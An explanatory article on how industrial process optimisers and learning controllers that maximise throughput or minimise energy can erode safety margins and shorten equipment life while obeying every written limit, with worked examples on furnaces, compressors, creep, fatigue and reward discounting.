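# Industrial optimisers that gain throughput or save energy at the cost of equipment and safety margins

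## What does an industrial optimiser control, and what can its objective leave out?

An industrial optimiser is software that chooses a plant's operating targets, such as how hot a furnace runs or how fast feed enters a column. Refineries and chemical plants have used optimisers for decades, and power stations, heating networks and factories also use them. The owner gives the optimiser a list of limits and an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, usually tonnes per hour or energy per tonne. A plant can do well on that objective and stay within every listed limit, yet still wear out its equipment early or lose the safety margin it needs to handle a disturbance.

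*Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a post in a process-safety newsletter, imagines an AI controller that maximises throughput on a refinery's crude unit. In this unit, a furnace heats crude oil and a tall column, the fractionator, splits it into naphtha, diesel and heavier products. The controller's designers give it sensible limits. It must keep the furnace's bridgewall temperature (the gas temperature at the exit of the firebox) below a maximum, and it must not flood the fractionator, which happens when vapour rises so fast that liquid can no longer run down. In training, the controller learns that running very close to those limits yields 1–2% more product, so it runs there all the time. If an instrument then drifts, a valve sticks, or the flow of cooled liquid back to the top of the column suddenly drops, the unit may not be able to absorb an upset that it would have absorbed when it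 ran further from its limits.

This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often such things happen, though according to the post many existing controllers already tend to behave this way. It does isolate the problem, because the limits were correct, the software stayed within them, and the extra production was real.

### Integrity, margin, window and protection

Engineers distinguish asset integrity from safety margins. Asset integrity is the ability of equipment to do its job safely throughout its intended life. A furnace tube has integrity if its wall will still be thick enough to hold the internal pressure in its last planned year of service. A safety margin is the distance between where the plant runs now and the point at which harm or loss of control can begin. If a compressor starts to surge (the gas flow repeatedly reverses) below 70% of its rated flow, and the operators keep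 it at 85%, the margin is 15 percentage points.

The operating window is the range of conditions in which equipment can run for a long time without unacceptable damage. It often has both a lower and an upper limit. For example, cooling water in a heat exchanger has to move fast enough to keep silt from settling in the tubes, but slowly enough not to scour them. A protection layer is a safeguard that acts when normal control fails, such as the spring-loaded relief valve on a steam boiler, which opens at its set pressure regardless of what the control computer is doing.

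A plant can have some of these properties without the others. The crude unit above stayed within its limits and kept its relief valves but lost most of its margin. A heat exchanger can be far from any dangerous pressure and still have tubes that will leak weeks or months later.

### From the valve up to the plan

Large plants arrange their control in layers, with the higher layers acting more slowly and giving more weight to economics. At the bottom, local controllers each hold one measurement at its setpoint, or target value. Most use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which adjusts a valve according to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In the crude unit, one such controller adjusts the fuel valve to keep the oil leaving the furnace at, say, 360 °C. It responds within seconds and does not use the price of diesel in its calculation.

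Local controllers interfere with one another. More feed cools the oil leaving the furnace, and more firing sends more vapour up the column. Model predictive control (MPC), which sits one level above them, coordinates them using a mathematical model of these interactions. It forecasts how the unit would respond to different sequences of moves, picks the best sequence within the limits, carries out only the first move, and repeats the process with new measurements.

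Real-time optimisation (RTO) supplies the targets that MPC tracks. It runs at intervals of hours to a few days, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). A price change or a disturbance can also trigger it, as Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) note in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*. Traditional RTO waits for the plant to settle, adjusts its model to match the latest measurements, and solves for the most profitable steady state. In planning and scheduling, the layers above RTO, the company decides over longer periods which crude to buy and what to make from it.

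Each control layer takes its targets from the one above, so good control at a lower layer doesn't protect against a bad target. If a higher layer sets a furnace temperature that will ruin the tubes in three years, the local controller will hold the furnace at that temperature as it would any other.

### Where learning systems enter, and whether they act

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a reward, usually in a simulator first. It can be used at almost any level of the control hierarchy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes RL agents that tune PID controllers at the lowest level and others that adjust setpoints as markets change. In one arrangement, an RL agent sets the economic schedule and an MPC system below it enforces the limits.

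Other designs separate the layers less clearly. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a simulated chemical reactor to steer it continuously towards good economic performance, with a conventional controller implementing the network's output. Unlike RTO, this design does not have to wait for a steady state, which the process may never reach if disturbances are frequent.

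Industrial agents built on language models are used more often to assist users than for control. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on foundation models, which are broadly trained models that include large language models. Of the 230 purposes it recorded, 71 were helping users and 23 were control. Three quarters of the systems were prototypes or in early validation, and 9.1% were at or near deployment. The literature search ended in September 2025, so the figures probably understate what plants are running now.

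Whether a person or the software decides on the setpoint matters more for safety than the type of model. In advisory use, the software recommends a setpoint and a person decides whether to adopt it. Evonik described such a system on 16 November 2026. At its Marl and Antwerp sites, a dashboard shows operators an efficient operating point from models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. Steam use per unit of product has fallen by about 6% in the first applications.

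In closed-loop use, which is no longer new, the software changes the setpoint or moves the valve itself. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt an RL controller that had run a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several RL agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which strips carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia.

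Honeywell (2026) introduced a control platform on 9 June whose agents make recommendations and take some decisions automatically. Honeywell demonstrated it live at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, where Borouge had declared the proof of concept complete in January, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). Honeywell does not say whether the agents are language models. All these are companies' accounts of their own projects, so they are better evidence that the systems exist than that they work well.

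An optimiser that only makes recommendations is also in effect controlling the plant if the operator accepts every one. Operator review helps if the operator has information the software lacks, such as last month's inspection report on a thinning pipe, and has time to use it.

### The problem the software solves

Under the variety of methods lies one generic problem:

> choose *u* to maximise profit(*x*, *u*)
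>
> subject to *f*(*x*, *u*) = 0 and *g*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0

Here *u* stands for the actions, such as feed rates and temperatures, each within its own permitted range. The plant's state, *x*, is what results from those actions, such as concentrations and pressures. The equation *f* = 0 is the model of the plant once it has settled. Engineers write the constraints, *g*, so that a value of zero or less is acceptable. For the furnace, *g* would include the bridgewall temperature minus its maximum. When that difference is zero, the plant is running at the limit and the constraint is "active".

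Dake and colleagues simulate a plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. The optimiser can set the three feed rates, two recycle fractions and the reactor temperature. Profit is the revenue from vinyl acetate minus the cost of raw materials, of the energy to process the recycled streams, and of handling the purge streams (material bled off to stop impurities building up). The best operating point has the reactor at 427.1 kelvin (about 154 °C) and earns $292.87 a second, which is 7.4% of revenue, a margin they call typical of commodity chemicals. At that margin, a saving worth 1% of revenue raises profit by about 13.5%, which helps explain why companies chase gains of one or two per cent.

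That profit function leaves out equipment integrity. Reactor temperature is one of the decisions, but the function puts no price on the condition of the catalyst or the vessel. If two operating points earn the same profit and one ages the catalyst twice as fast, the function rates them equal. If the harsher one earns a dollar more, the function rates it higher. This is not a criticism of Dake and colleagues, who built the benchmark to test models.

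An omission like this does not always cause harm. Zhuo and colleagues used a reward that penalised only the opening of a coolant valve and the deviation of a concentration from its target. It did not discourage the constant small movements that wear a valve out. The trained network's output was still much smoother than the rival method's, varying by about 0.005 rather than 0.05. That is good for the valve, but it was a side effect, and a different reactor or reward might have produced the opposite.

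Integrity can also be missing from the constraints. The function *g* contains only the limits that somebody wrote down, for quantities that can be measured or calculated. In the crude unit, these were bridgewall temperature and flooding. The refinery might buy a cheaper crude with more of the organic acids that corrode hot steel pipe. Unless an engineer adds a limit to account for this corrosion, the optimiser can raise flow and temperature in the vulnerable pipe while still satisfying *g*.

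Even a limit included in *g* may be broken in the plant, because the optimiser often has to calculate the constrained quantity from a model. Dake and colleagues trained two kinds of model on data from their simulated plant. One combined known physics with a neural network, and the other learned nearly everything from data. Both reproduced the measurements accurately, but in the worst case, operating points chosen using the physics-based model lost close to 30% of the attainable profit, and those chosen using the other lost over 50%. The experiment did not measure whether limits were broken, but a model this wrong about the best operating point could presumably also be wrong about a temperature or pressure there.

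An objective can also leave out effects that come too late. Steady-state RTO doesn't include the future at all, because *f* = 0 describes a settled plant. MPC and RL do include future steps, but Bloor and colleagues write their version of the problem as a sum of costs over a fixed number of steps, so anything that happens after the last step adds nothing. RL without a fixed end usually discounts later rewards, which has much the same effect on damage that takes years to build up. Even if an objective includes a reasonable price for a cracked pipe, that price has no effect when the pipe cracks after the horizon.

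Optimisers that do take ageing into account may handle only half of it. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide by cycling gas through beds of a solid sorbent, which takes up carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. In one scenario the sorbent gradually lost capacity. The system detected the drift in methane purity before any limit broke, retrained its model and chose new setpoints. With retraining data from the sorbent's final condition, purity stayed above 92.4% once the plant had finished moving to the new setpoints. (Data from across the remaining range of ageing led to operation outside the limits.)

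The optimiser adapted as the sorbent aged, and a plant that ignored the ageing would do worse. But the simulation treated the sorbent's loss of capacity as an outside disturbance, so the optimiser could not choose settings that would slow the ageing.

### Why the objective is usually throughput or energy

Owners mostly pick these objectives because they are measurable. Flow and power meters take readings continuously, and what they measure has a price. An inspector may measure the wall of a given pipe only once in several years, often during a shutdown. At one reading a minute, four years of operation produce about 2.1 million flow readings, but perhaps only one new measurement of the pipe wall. Some plants have permanent corrosion sensors, but only at selected points. A lost tenth of a millimetre of steel has no price until somebody estimates when the pipe will need replacing and what a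 leak would cost.

Companies report their results in the same terms. Evonik reports figures for steam and carbon dioxide. It also mentions the safety margins that operators traditionally keep in such plants, but those protect product quality, so trimming them too far spoils a batch rather than bursting a pipe. Yokogawa reports that the Fadhili plant used 10–15% less amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, used about 5% less power, and ran more steadily.

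The effect on the condition of the Fadhili equipment is hard to guess. If the saving comes from circulating less amine for the same amount of gas, each litre carries more acid gas, and heavily loaded amine tends to corrode carbon steel more. Gentler heating and steadier operation would have the opposite effect. Corrosion measurements from before and after the change would help to separate the two effects, but Yokogawa's announcement includes none.

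## Why does an optimiser that obeys every limit use up the safety margin?

Even when engineers have written down every limit correctly and their model of the plant is accurate, an optimiser will tend to run the plant at one or more of those limits, because the most profitable operating point usually lies there.

### Why the best point lies on a limit

Suppose an optimiser controls only the feed rate. If each extra tonne earns more than it costs to process, profit rises with feed, and the optimiser keeps adding feed until it reaches a limit, such as the furnace's maximum temperature or the point where the column is about to flood. If profit instead peaks before any limit is reached and then falls, the best feed rate is clear of every limit. There is no early peak if the objective is simply tonnes per hour.

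The same logic holds for many decisions at once. Once the model *f* = 0 has been used to work out the plant's state for any choice of settings, the best point satisfies:

> ∇profit = λ₁∇*g*₁ + λ₂∇*g*₂ + …
>
> with every λ ≥ 0, and λ × *g* = 0 for every limit

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each setting the optimiser can change. Each λ is a "shadow price", roughly the profit the plant would gain if its engineers relaxed the matching limit by one unit. The second line makes λ zero for any limit the plant has not reached. So at the optimum, either profit is flat in every direction, as at the top of a hill, or the plant has reached at least one limit.

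These conditions assign a cost to distance from a limit but no benefit. If the shadow price of the furnace limit is $500 a day per degree, running ten degrees cooler costs about $5,000 a day. Nothing in the objective offsets that cost, because *g* ≤ 0 is a yes-or-no test. A furnace ten degrees below its maximum passes it no better than one a tenth of a degree below.

*Plantwide Control for Economic Optimum Operation of a Recycle Process* (Jagtap, Kaistha and Skogestad, 2011) simulated a reactor followed by two distillation columns and found the best operating point at several feed rates. Across these feed rates, limits became active one after another.

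| Feed (kmol/h) | Reactor temperature | Active limits | Profit ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 64 °C | Reactor volume | 1.94 |
| 100 | 70 °C | Reactor volume, first column's boiling rate | 2.88 |
| 170 | 100 °C (maximum) | The same two, reactor temperature | 4.24 |
| 182.1 (most profitable) | 100 °C | The same three | 4.38 |
| 188.7 (most possible) | 100 °C | The same three, second column's boiling rate | 4.35 |

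Maximising profit gives the fourth row, with three limits active. Maximising throughput gives the fifth, which earns about $28,000 a year less and has a fourth limit active, leaving no adjustment free. The most conventional of the four control schemes compared lost up to about 7% of profit because it had to stay far enough from the limits to withstand a worst-case disturbance.

An active limit can also remove one of the plant's ways of responding to trouble. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a vessel that separates the gas and liquid coming out of a well. A compressor normally holds the vessel at 70 bar by speeding up when more gas arrives. When the objective is maximum production, the feed rises until the compressor is at full speed, and a second controller then holds the pressure by closing the feed valve. Skogestad notes that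 this is economically optimal, and it works. But at full speed the compressor cannot speed up any further to handle a burst of gas, so the pressure now depends on the feed valve, whereas at 80% speed either could have responded.

Spare room like this looks like lost output on a production report, 1–2% for the imaginary crude unit in *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*. The trade literature also describes it as a loss. McBul, of OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, writes that operators keep a "comfort zone" away from the limits, and counts it as lost profit potential. ABB's *Reduce process variability, increase throughput, and reduce carbon footprint*, a page selling control software, cites growing pressure on energy companies to run close to their limits.

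### A furnace with a 600 °C limit

Take a furnace whose outlet temperature should stay below 600 °C. The temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the operators keep the average at 588 °C, three standard deviations below the limit. If the variation follows a bell curve, the furnace is above 600 °C for 0.13% of the time, or about 12 hours a year.

The company then installs a better controller, which halves the standard deviation to 2 °C. The effect on safety depends on how the average temperature changes afterwards.

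| | Old control | Better control, average unchanged | Better control, same time above limit | Better control, average moved to 597 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 588 °C | 588 °C | 594 °C | 597 °C |
| Standard deviation | 4 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| Time above 600 °C | 0.13% | About one part in a billion | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Time to reach 600 °C at 2 °C a minute | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

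In the last column, the furnace spends about 24 days a year above its limit. This still meets the limit in an optimiser that plans with steady-state averages, because the average temperature of 597 °C is below 600 °C. Without an instruction to allow for variation, the optimiser would raise the average to 600 °C, and the furnace would be above its limit half the time.

An existing rule of thumb would also give a figure close to 597 °C. In *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, Muske and Finegan reviewed the formulas that companies use to predict how much closer to a limit they can operate with improved control. One formula has a suggested violation rate of 5%, which Muske and Finegan note its proponents do not justify. Allowing this furnace to exceed its limit 5% of the time would put the average at 596.7 °C.

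The bottom row of the table matters when something breaks. Suppose the fuel valve sticks open and the temperature climbs by 2 °C a minute. If the temperature starts at 588 °C, the operators have six minutes to notice, work out the cause and cut the fuel before the furnace reaches its limit. If it starts at 597 °C, they have a minute and a half.

### More work for the safeguards

Most plants don't rely on operators alone. Say this furnace also has an automatic shutdown that acts at 610 °C. Safety engineers estimate the risk that remains with a simple product:

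> accidents per year = demands on the safeguard per year × probability that it fails on demand

A demand is any event that would cause the accident if the safeguard did nothing. An upset has to add 22 °C to reach the shutdown temperature when the average is 588 °C, but only 13 °C when the average is 597 °C. Small upsets are more common than large ones, so suppose that raising the average increases demands from one in ten years to one a year. If the shutdown still fails one time in a hundred, the accident rate rises from 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one in 1,000 years, to 1 × 0.01 per year, or one in 100 years.

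One demand on the safety system in ten years is a realistic starting point. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains how Britain's process industries do this calculation, called layer of protection analysis. The standard it cites does not allow a plant to claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Even a well-run plant should therefore expect about one demand a decade from control failures alone. The optimiser adds the upsets that the old margin used to absorb.

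Raising the average temperature can also weaken the alarms. If a furnace is heating by 2 °C a minute, an alarm at 598 °C would give the operators six minutes before the shutdown temperature. Under the old control, that alarm would be on less than 1% of the time. With the average at 597 °C, it would be on about 31% of the time, so the plant would have to raise the alarm setting, perhaps to 604 °C, which would leave the operators three minutes.

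That can reduce safety more than it seems to. Chambers analyses the overfilling of a petrol tank, the kind of accident that caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Staff send fuel to the wrong tank in one of every 200 transfers, which at 50 transfers a year is once in four years. An alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic shut-off can each prevent the overfill, and each fails one time in ten. Together they cut the overfill rate to one in 4,000 years. But the second operator's check counts only if that person can stop the transfer in time. If not, the check gets no credit in the analysis, and the rate rises to one in 400 years.

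The same rule applies to the furnace. Suppose its alarm originally stopped nine upsets in ten, and the accident rate was one in 10,000 years. If three minutes is too short for the operators to act, the alarm no longer cuts the accident rate tenfold. The number of demands also rises tenfold, so the rate becomes one in 100 years. These numbers are invented, but the method does multiply the factors this way. The plant's safety study would not show the change unless somebody redid it, because it would still use the demand rate estimated for a furnace at 588 °C.

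### When the objective is energy

An optimiser told to save energy can use up margin without raising output, for example by running a centrifugal compressor closer to surge. A compressor surges when its flow falls too low, and the consequences range from strong vibration to complete breakdown, according to Schulze and Richter (2023) in *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems*. Researchers have designed controllers that can stabilise a compressor very close to surge, but Schulze and Richter say that running there conflicts with what industry usually requires for safety and availability, so plants normally stay away from surge.

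Keeping a compressor away from surge takes power. When demand is low, a recycle valve sends compressed gas back to the inlet to keep the flow up. The compressor then compresses the same gas again, which looks like waste if only energy use is counted.

Honeywell (2024) describes reducing wasted energy at a gas compression plant in the Middle East. Operators had been running the compressors at high constant speeds with the recycle valves partly open. Most of the machines had never had a surge test on site, so their controllers used the manufacturer's estimate of where surge began. Engineers ran the tests, updated the surge limits, and reduced the compressor speeds and valve openings. For one compressor stage, they calculated that cutting the valve opening from about 34% to 3% and slowing the machine could reduce its power use from 4,690 to 2,490 kilowatts. The plant saved $1.864 million a year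 in fuel.

Much of this was sensible. The tests replaced an estimated limit with a measured one, and slower machines probably last longer. But the engineers also found during the tests that the speed controllers could not hold their setpoints. Honeywell thinks the operators had probably run the machines that way because of the poor speed control and unstable inlet conditions. The "wasted" gas was partly compensating for a fault, so people left some of the valves partly open until it could be repaired. Minimising the fuel bill alone would not have required an optimiser to check for such a fault.

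Stations with several compressors must also divide the flow between them. A common practice is to keep every machine equally far from surge. Dong, Zagorowska and Mercangöz (2025), in *Optimizing Parallel Gas Compressor Operations Under Flow Disturbances*, simulated software that instead divides the flow to minimise total power. Surge enters their problem only through a minimum flow for each machine, so staying further away does not improve the objective. At high loads, the simplest version of the optimiser was sensitive to disturbances because it relied heavily on one compressor that was very efficient at exactly the right flow and much less so nearby. A version that allowed for fluctuating flow used 4.3% less energy. The division that looks optimal when disturbances are ignored can therefore use more energy than one that allows for them.

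An optimiser that obeys every limit doesn't always use up the safety margin. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) simulated three compressors whose safe flow range shifted over time. Its cautious method treated 97.6% fewer unsafe settings as safe than a standard approximation of the limits did, but its accumulated shortfall from the best achievable result was about three times as large.

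Energy optimisers can also switch off running spares. In industrial refrigeration, compressors typically use more than 85% of the energy and often run well below full capacity. *Utilizing Load Shifting for Optimal Compressor Sequencing in Industrial Refrigeration* (2024) treats this as a sign of possible savings. Suppose the cooling load equals the full output of 1.2 compressors. Three machines can share it at 40% each, and if one trips, the other two go to 60%. Running only two machines at 60% may use less power, but if one trips, the other can supply only five-sixths of the load until a third starts up. A few minutes of reduced cooling hardly matters in a food warehouse, but it might matter if the refrigeration is cooling a reaction that produces its own heat.

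Gas pipeline operators choose how many spare compressors to install based partly on the minimum flow they have guaranteed to customers, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Configuration Impacts Availability, Fuel Consumption And Pipeline Capacity* (2010). An energy objective includes the energy used to keep a spare running but not the guaranteed flow that the spare protects.

### Does less variation justify moving closer?

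Control engineers agree that plants should keep a distance from their limits, but say the distance is there to absorb variation. They argue that if better control reduces the variation, the plant can run closer to its limits without added risk.

This is mainstream practice. In Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control*, the consultant Hans Heinz Eder calls it "squeeze and shift". One of Eder's examples is a furnace whose tube material limits its temperature, where smaller temperature swings allow a smaller safety margin. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Process Control for the Process Industries Part 2* (2017) gives the slogan as "narrow the variance, shift the target".

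The practice works well for product quality. Muske and Finegan tested it on a real column that concentrates ethanol to at least 74% by weight. Under the old, mostly manual control, the product averaged 79.8% and fell below the minimum 4.2% of the time. Better control lowered the average to 74.5%, reducing its distance from the limit from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5, and the product fell below the minimum 4.3% of the time.

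A simple formula describes the move when the violation rate stays the same:

> shift = (1 − new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × old distance from the limit

For the furnace, this gives half of 12 °C, so the average rises to 594 °C, the third case in the earlier table. The defence is right about routine variation, because the furnace is above 600 °C no more often than before.

Better control doesn't make faults smaller. A fuel valve that sticks open heats the furnace by 2 °C a minute whether the standard deviation of the temperature was 4 °C or 2 °C. Because the furnace now runs closer to its limit, it reaches that limit in three minutes instead of six.

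A faulty sensor makes the point even more clearly. Suppose the thermometer starts to read 5 °C too low. The controller then holds the reading at its target, and the real temperature is 5 °C higher. Under the old control, the true average becomes 593 °C and the furnace is above its limit 4% of the time. Under the new control, with the average moved to 594 °C, the true average becomes 599 °C and the furnace is too hot 31% of the time. The two arrangements were equally safe by the formula, and the same fault makes one of them nearly eight times worse. (Had the company kept the average at 588 °C, the better controller would have cut the figure to about 0.02%.)

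An alarm that uses the same thermometer won't help. Chambers' tank analysis gives the high-level alarm no credit when the gauge has stuck, because the alarm depends on that gauge. For similar reasons, Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues for keeping the final safeguards separate from the control system.

The data used to justify a move will rarely contain such faults. Muske and Finegan collected 240 minutes of measurements under the old control and 90 minutes under the new. That is enough to measure routine variation in ethanol, where a mistake means a weak batch, but not to estimate the risk from a valve that sticks once in five years.

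A contributor to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, writes that variability usually accounts for less of the operators' margin than a long list of other factors, including measurement error, abnormal operation, unknown changes in raw materials and deteriorating equipment. The list also includes "war stories", so some of the margin may be habit that a plant could safely give up. But the formula above shrinks the whole margin, including the part that allowed for worn equipment and bad readings.

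A more careful version of the practice reserves part of the distance to the limit for safety. In Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025), R. Russell Rhinehart gives the example of a distillation column whose equipment can take a pressure of 38.5 units. Rhinehart reserves one unit and lets only the rest of the distance shrink as control improves. That protects the vessel from overpressure, but the column can also flood if it carries too much vapour. It can carry more at higher pressure, so the lowest pressure in normal operation determines how much vapour is safe. In the example, better control raises that lowest pressure from about 33.5 to 36 units, and the plant uses the difference to run about 25% more vapour. A fault that drops the pressure back to 33.5 would now flood the column, which used to run at that pressure routinely.

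Whether a particular move is safe therefore depends on which faults the old distance from the limit protected against, and a controller's performance record doesn't show this. According to AIChE's article, control specialists reduce the variation, but the people who run the plant decide how far to shift the target and should not take that decision lightly. A closed-loop optimiser can make that shift automatically whenever its calculations favour it, unless those people have restricted how far it may go.

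## Why does damage to equipment not show up in a short-term objective?

Most damage to equipment builds up while the equipment is running within its limits. Hot steel slowly stretches, metal cracks a little further each time it heats and cools, and batteries lose capacity even when idle. An objective based on an hour's production or energy use can miss this damage because each hour adds very little of it and its consequences come after the period the optimiser plans for. Instruments also measure the damage poorly, and it may be rare in the data the optimiser learned from or missing from the simulator.

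These causes need separate remedies. A better corrosion sensor won't help an optimiser that plans only a day ahead, and planning further ahead makes no difference if its model leaves out equipment damage.

### Creep: ten degrees for half the life

Creep is the slow, permanent stretching of hot metal under load, and it limits the life of furnace tubes and steam pipes. Engineers often estimate it with the Larson–Miller relation:

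> *P* = *T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *t* is the time to rupture in hours. For a given metal under a given stress, *P* stays the same, so the time to rupture at one temperature can be used to calculate the time to rupture at another.

Suppose a tube lasts 100,000 hours (11.4 years) at 900 K, or 627 °C. The base-10 logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so *P* = 900 × (20 + 5) = 22,500. At 910 K, the bracket must equal 22,500 ÷ 910, or 24.73, so log₁₀ *t* is 4.73 and *t* is about 53,000 hours. Running the tube 10 degrees hotter therefore shortens its life by almost half.

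The damage done in any one hour is tiny. An hour at 900 K uses up 0.001% of the tube's life, and an hour at 910 K uses up about 0.0019%. If replacing the tube costs $1 million, the extra wear at 910 K costs roughly $8.80 an hour, and no flow or power meter registers it. If the hotter setting produces $5 more product an hour, an optimiser that counts only product will choose it, and the company will lose a net $3.80 an hour without knowing.

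Average temperatures can also hide creep damage. A tube that spends half its time at 890 K and half at 910 K averages 900 K. Summing the fraction of life used at each temperature gives a life of about 83,000 hours, compared with 100,000 at a steady 900 K, because the hotter hours add more damage than the cooler hours avoid. Better control therefore lengthens the tube's life if it removes the swings without changing the average.

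These figures are approximate. Larson and Miller suggested the constant 20 for all metals, but *A Critical Analysis of the Conventionally Employed Creep Lifing Methods* (Abdallah, Gray and colleagues, 2014) reports that later work found it differs between alloys and isn't truly constant even for one alloy. For P91, a chromium steel common in power-station steam pipes, *Prediction of Residual Life of In-Service P91 Steel Joints* lists 20, 25, 33 and 42 as commonly used values. If the tube lasts 100,000 hours at 900 K, its predicted life at 910 K is about 53,000, 47,000, 38,000 and 30,000 hours respectively. Engineers could agree that the hotter setting is harmful and still disagree about whether it shortens the tube's life by half or by 70%.

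Alloy tests are also shorter than the 100,000 to 250,000 hours that power stations run, because nobody can test a new alloy for that long before using it. Abdallah and colleagues fitted the Larson–Miller relation to tests of under 5,000 hours on a widely used power-station steel, then compared its predictions with longer tests. The predictions were reasonable at lower temperatures, but at higher ones they overestimated how long the steel would last. That is the more dangerous error when an optimiser is raising the temperature. The relation also assumes constant stress, so if higher throughput raises the pressure in a tube, the tube's life will be shorter still.

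### Fatigue: starts that an energy meter doesn't count

Fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loading. Each time a boiler starts, the inside of a thick steel part heats faster than the outside, and the difference strains the metal. Engineers commonly add up the damage with Miner's rule:

> *D* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + …

For each kind of cycle, *n* is the number of cycles the part has been through and *N* is the number that would break it if it went through only that kind. The rule predicts failure when *D* reaches 1.

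Suppose a part can survive 2,000 cold starts or 10,000 warm starts after an overnight stop. The plant makes 10 cold starts and 50 warm starts a year, which uses 10/2,000 + 50/10,000, or 1%, of the part's life, so the part should last 100 years. An optimiser then starts shutting the boiler down on most nights to save fuel, and warm starts rise to 300 a year. This uses 10/2,000 + 300/10,000, or 3.5%, of the part's life each year, so it lasts less than 29 years. The energy meter records the fuel saved overnight and the fuel burned in restarting, but not the 250 extra warm starts a year.

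Research on learning controllers often has the same gap. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) says that most studies of RL for heating and cooling reward only comfort and low energy cost, and rarely measure how often the equipment switches on and off. The paper prices each heat pump start at €0.0133 by dividing the cost of a new compressor, about €2,000, by its 150,000 rated starts, which is Miner's rule with a single kind of cycle.

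Based on the paper's figures, extra starts may not always be a serious problem. One of its two learned controllers started the compressor 4.29 times a day in the coldest period, four times as often as the ordinary controller. Even at that rate, the compressor would take 96 years to reach its rated 150,000 starts. Either starting matters less for this machine than the paper implies, or the rating is based on gentler starts than a poor controller would produce.

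Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, although one severe load can change how much harm later, smaller loads do. Test pieces can also fail at totals well above or below 1. The rule treats fatigue separately from creep, while many hot parts suffer both. *Uncertainty quantification for damage mechanics models using the bootstrap method* (2024) fitted a more sophisticated damage model to fatigue and creep-fatigue tests at 600 °C, repeating the fit on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and the predicted lives still varied considerably.

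A fatigue cycle may also take days, since the metal has to heat up and cool down again. An objective calculated each hour from that hour's readings has no natural way to include the resulting damage.

### How far ahead a discounted objective reaches

An RL controller that discounts future rewards multiplies a reward *k* decisions away by γ*ᵏ*, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), the controller's effective horizon, which roughly measures how many decisions ahead it plans.

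A common discount factor is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions. Ahmed and colleagues use it with a decision every 15 minutes, so their controllers have an effective horizon of about 25 hours. With the same discount factor, a controller that makes decisions more often has a shorter horizon. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that makes a decision every 180 seconds for a research factory's heating network in Darmstadt, Germany. They tuned its discount factor by experiment, but at 0.99 the effective horizon would be 100 × 180 seconds, or five hours.

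At that setting, a cost five hours away counts for 37% of its full value, and a cost one day away for 0.8%. A failure three years away is 525,600 decisions in the future. Its weight has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point, so even a billion-dollar explosion would have no effect on the controller's choices.

Financial discounting is far milder. At 10% a year, a cost three years away counts at 75% of its value. To match that rate, a controller deciding every 180 seconds would need a discount factor of about 0.9999995. It would then have to learn by trial and error which of the half a million decisions it made over those three years had contributed to the failure, which is very hard.

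The problem affects nearer outcomes too. Lademann and colleagues think heavy discounting is one reason their controller didn't take advantage of daily changes in electricity prices. They suggest that maximising average reward without discounting would make controllers less short-sighted, but say that researchers have barely explored this approach. Training runs are also short, at seven days for the Darmstadt controller and 14 for the heat pump.

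### Why a longer horizon isn't enough

Planning further ahead helps only if the model contains a damage state, which is a running total of the damage done so far. A damage state *d* needs a second equation, alongside the one for the plant's state *x* and the actions *u*:

> *d*(next) = *d*(now) + *h*(*x*, *u*), with failure at *d* = 1

The function *h* is the damage done in one step. For the tube at 900 K, it is 1/100,000 per hour.

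Suppose the tube earns $100,000 a year at 900 K and $110,000 a year at 910 K. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the company can't replace it, so the income stops when it fails. The model would then predict these total earnings:

| | Three-year plan | Ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| No damage state, 900 K | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| No damage state, 910 K | $330,000 | $1,100,000 |
| With damage state, 900 K | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
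| With damage state, 910 K | $330,000 | $667,000 |

Without a damage state in the model, the hotter setting appears to earn $30,000 more over three years and $100,000 more over ten. A longer plan increases the error because the model keeps counting income from a tube that has already burst. With a damage state, the optimum over three years is still 910 K, since the tube fails after the plan ends. The optimum is 900 K only when the model has a damage state and the plan covers ten years.

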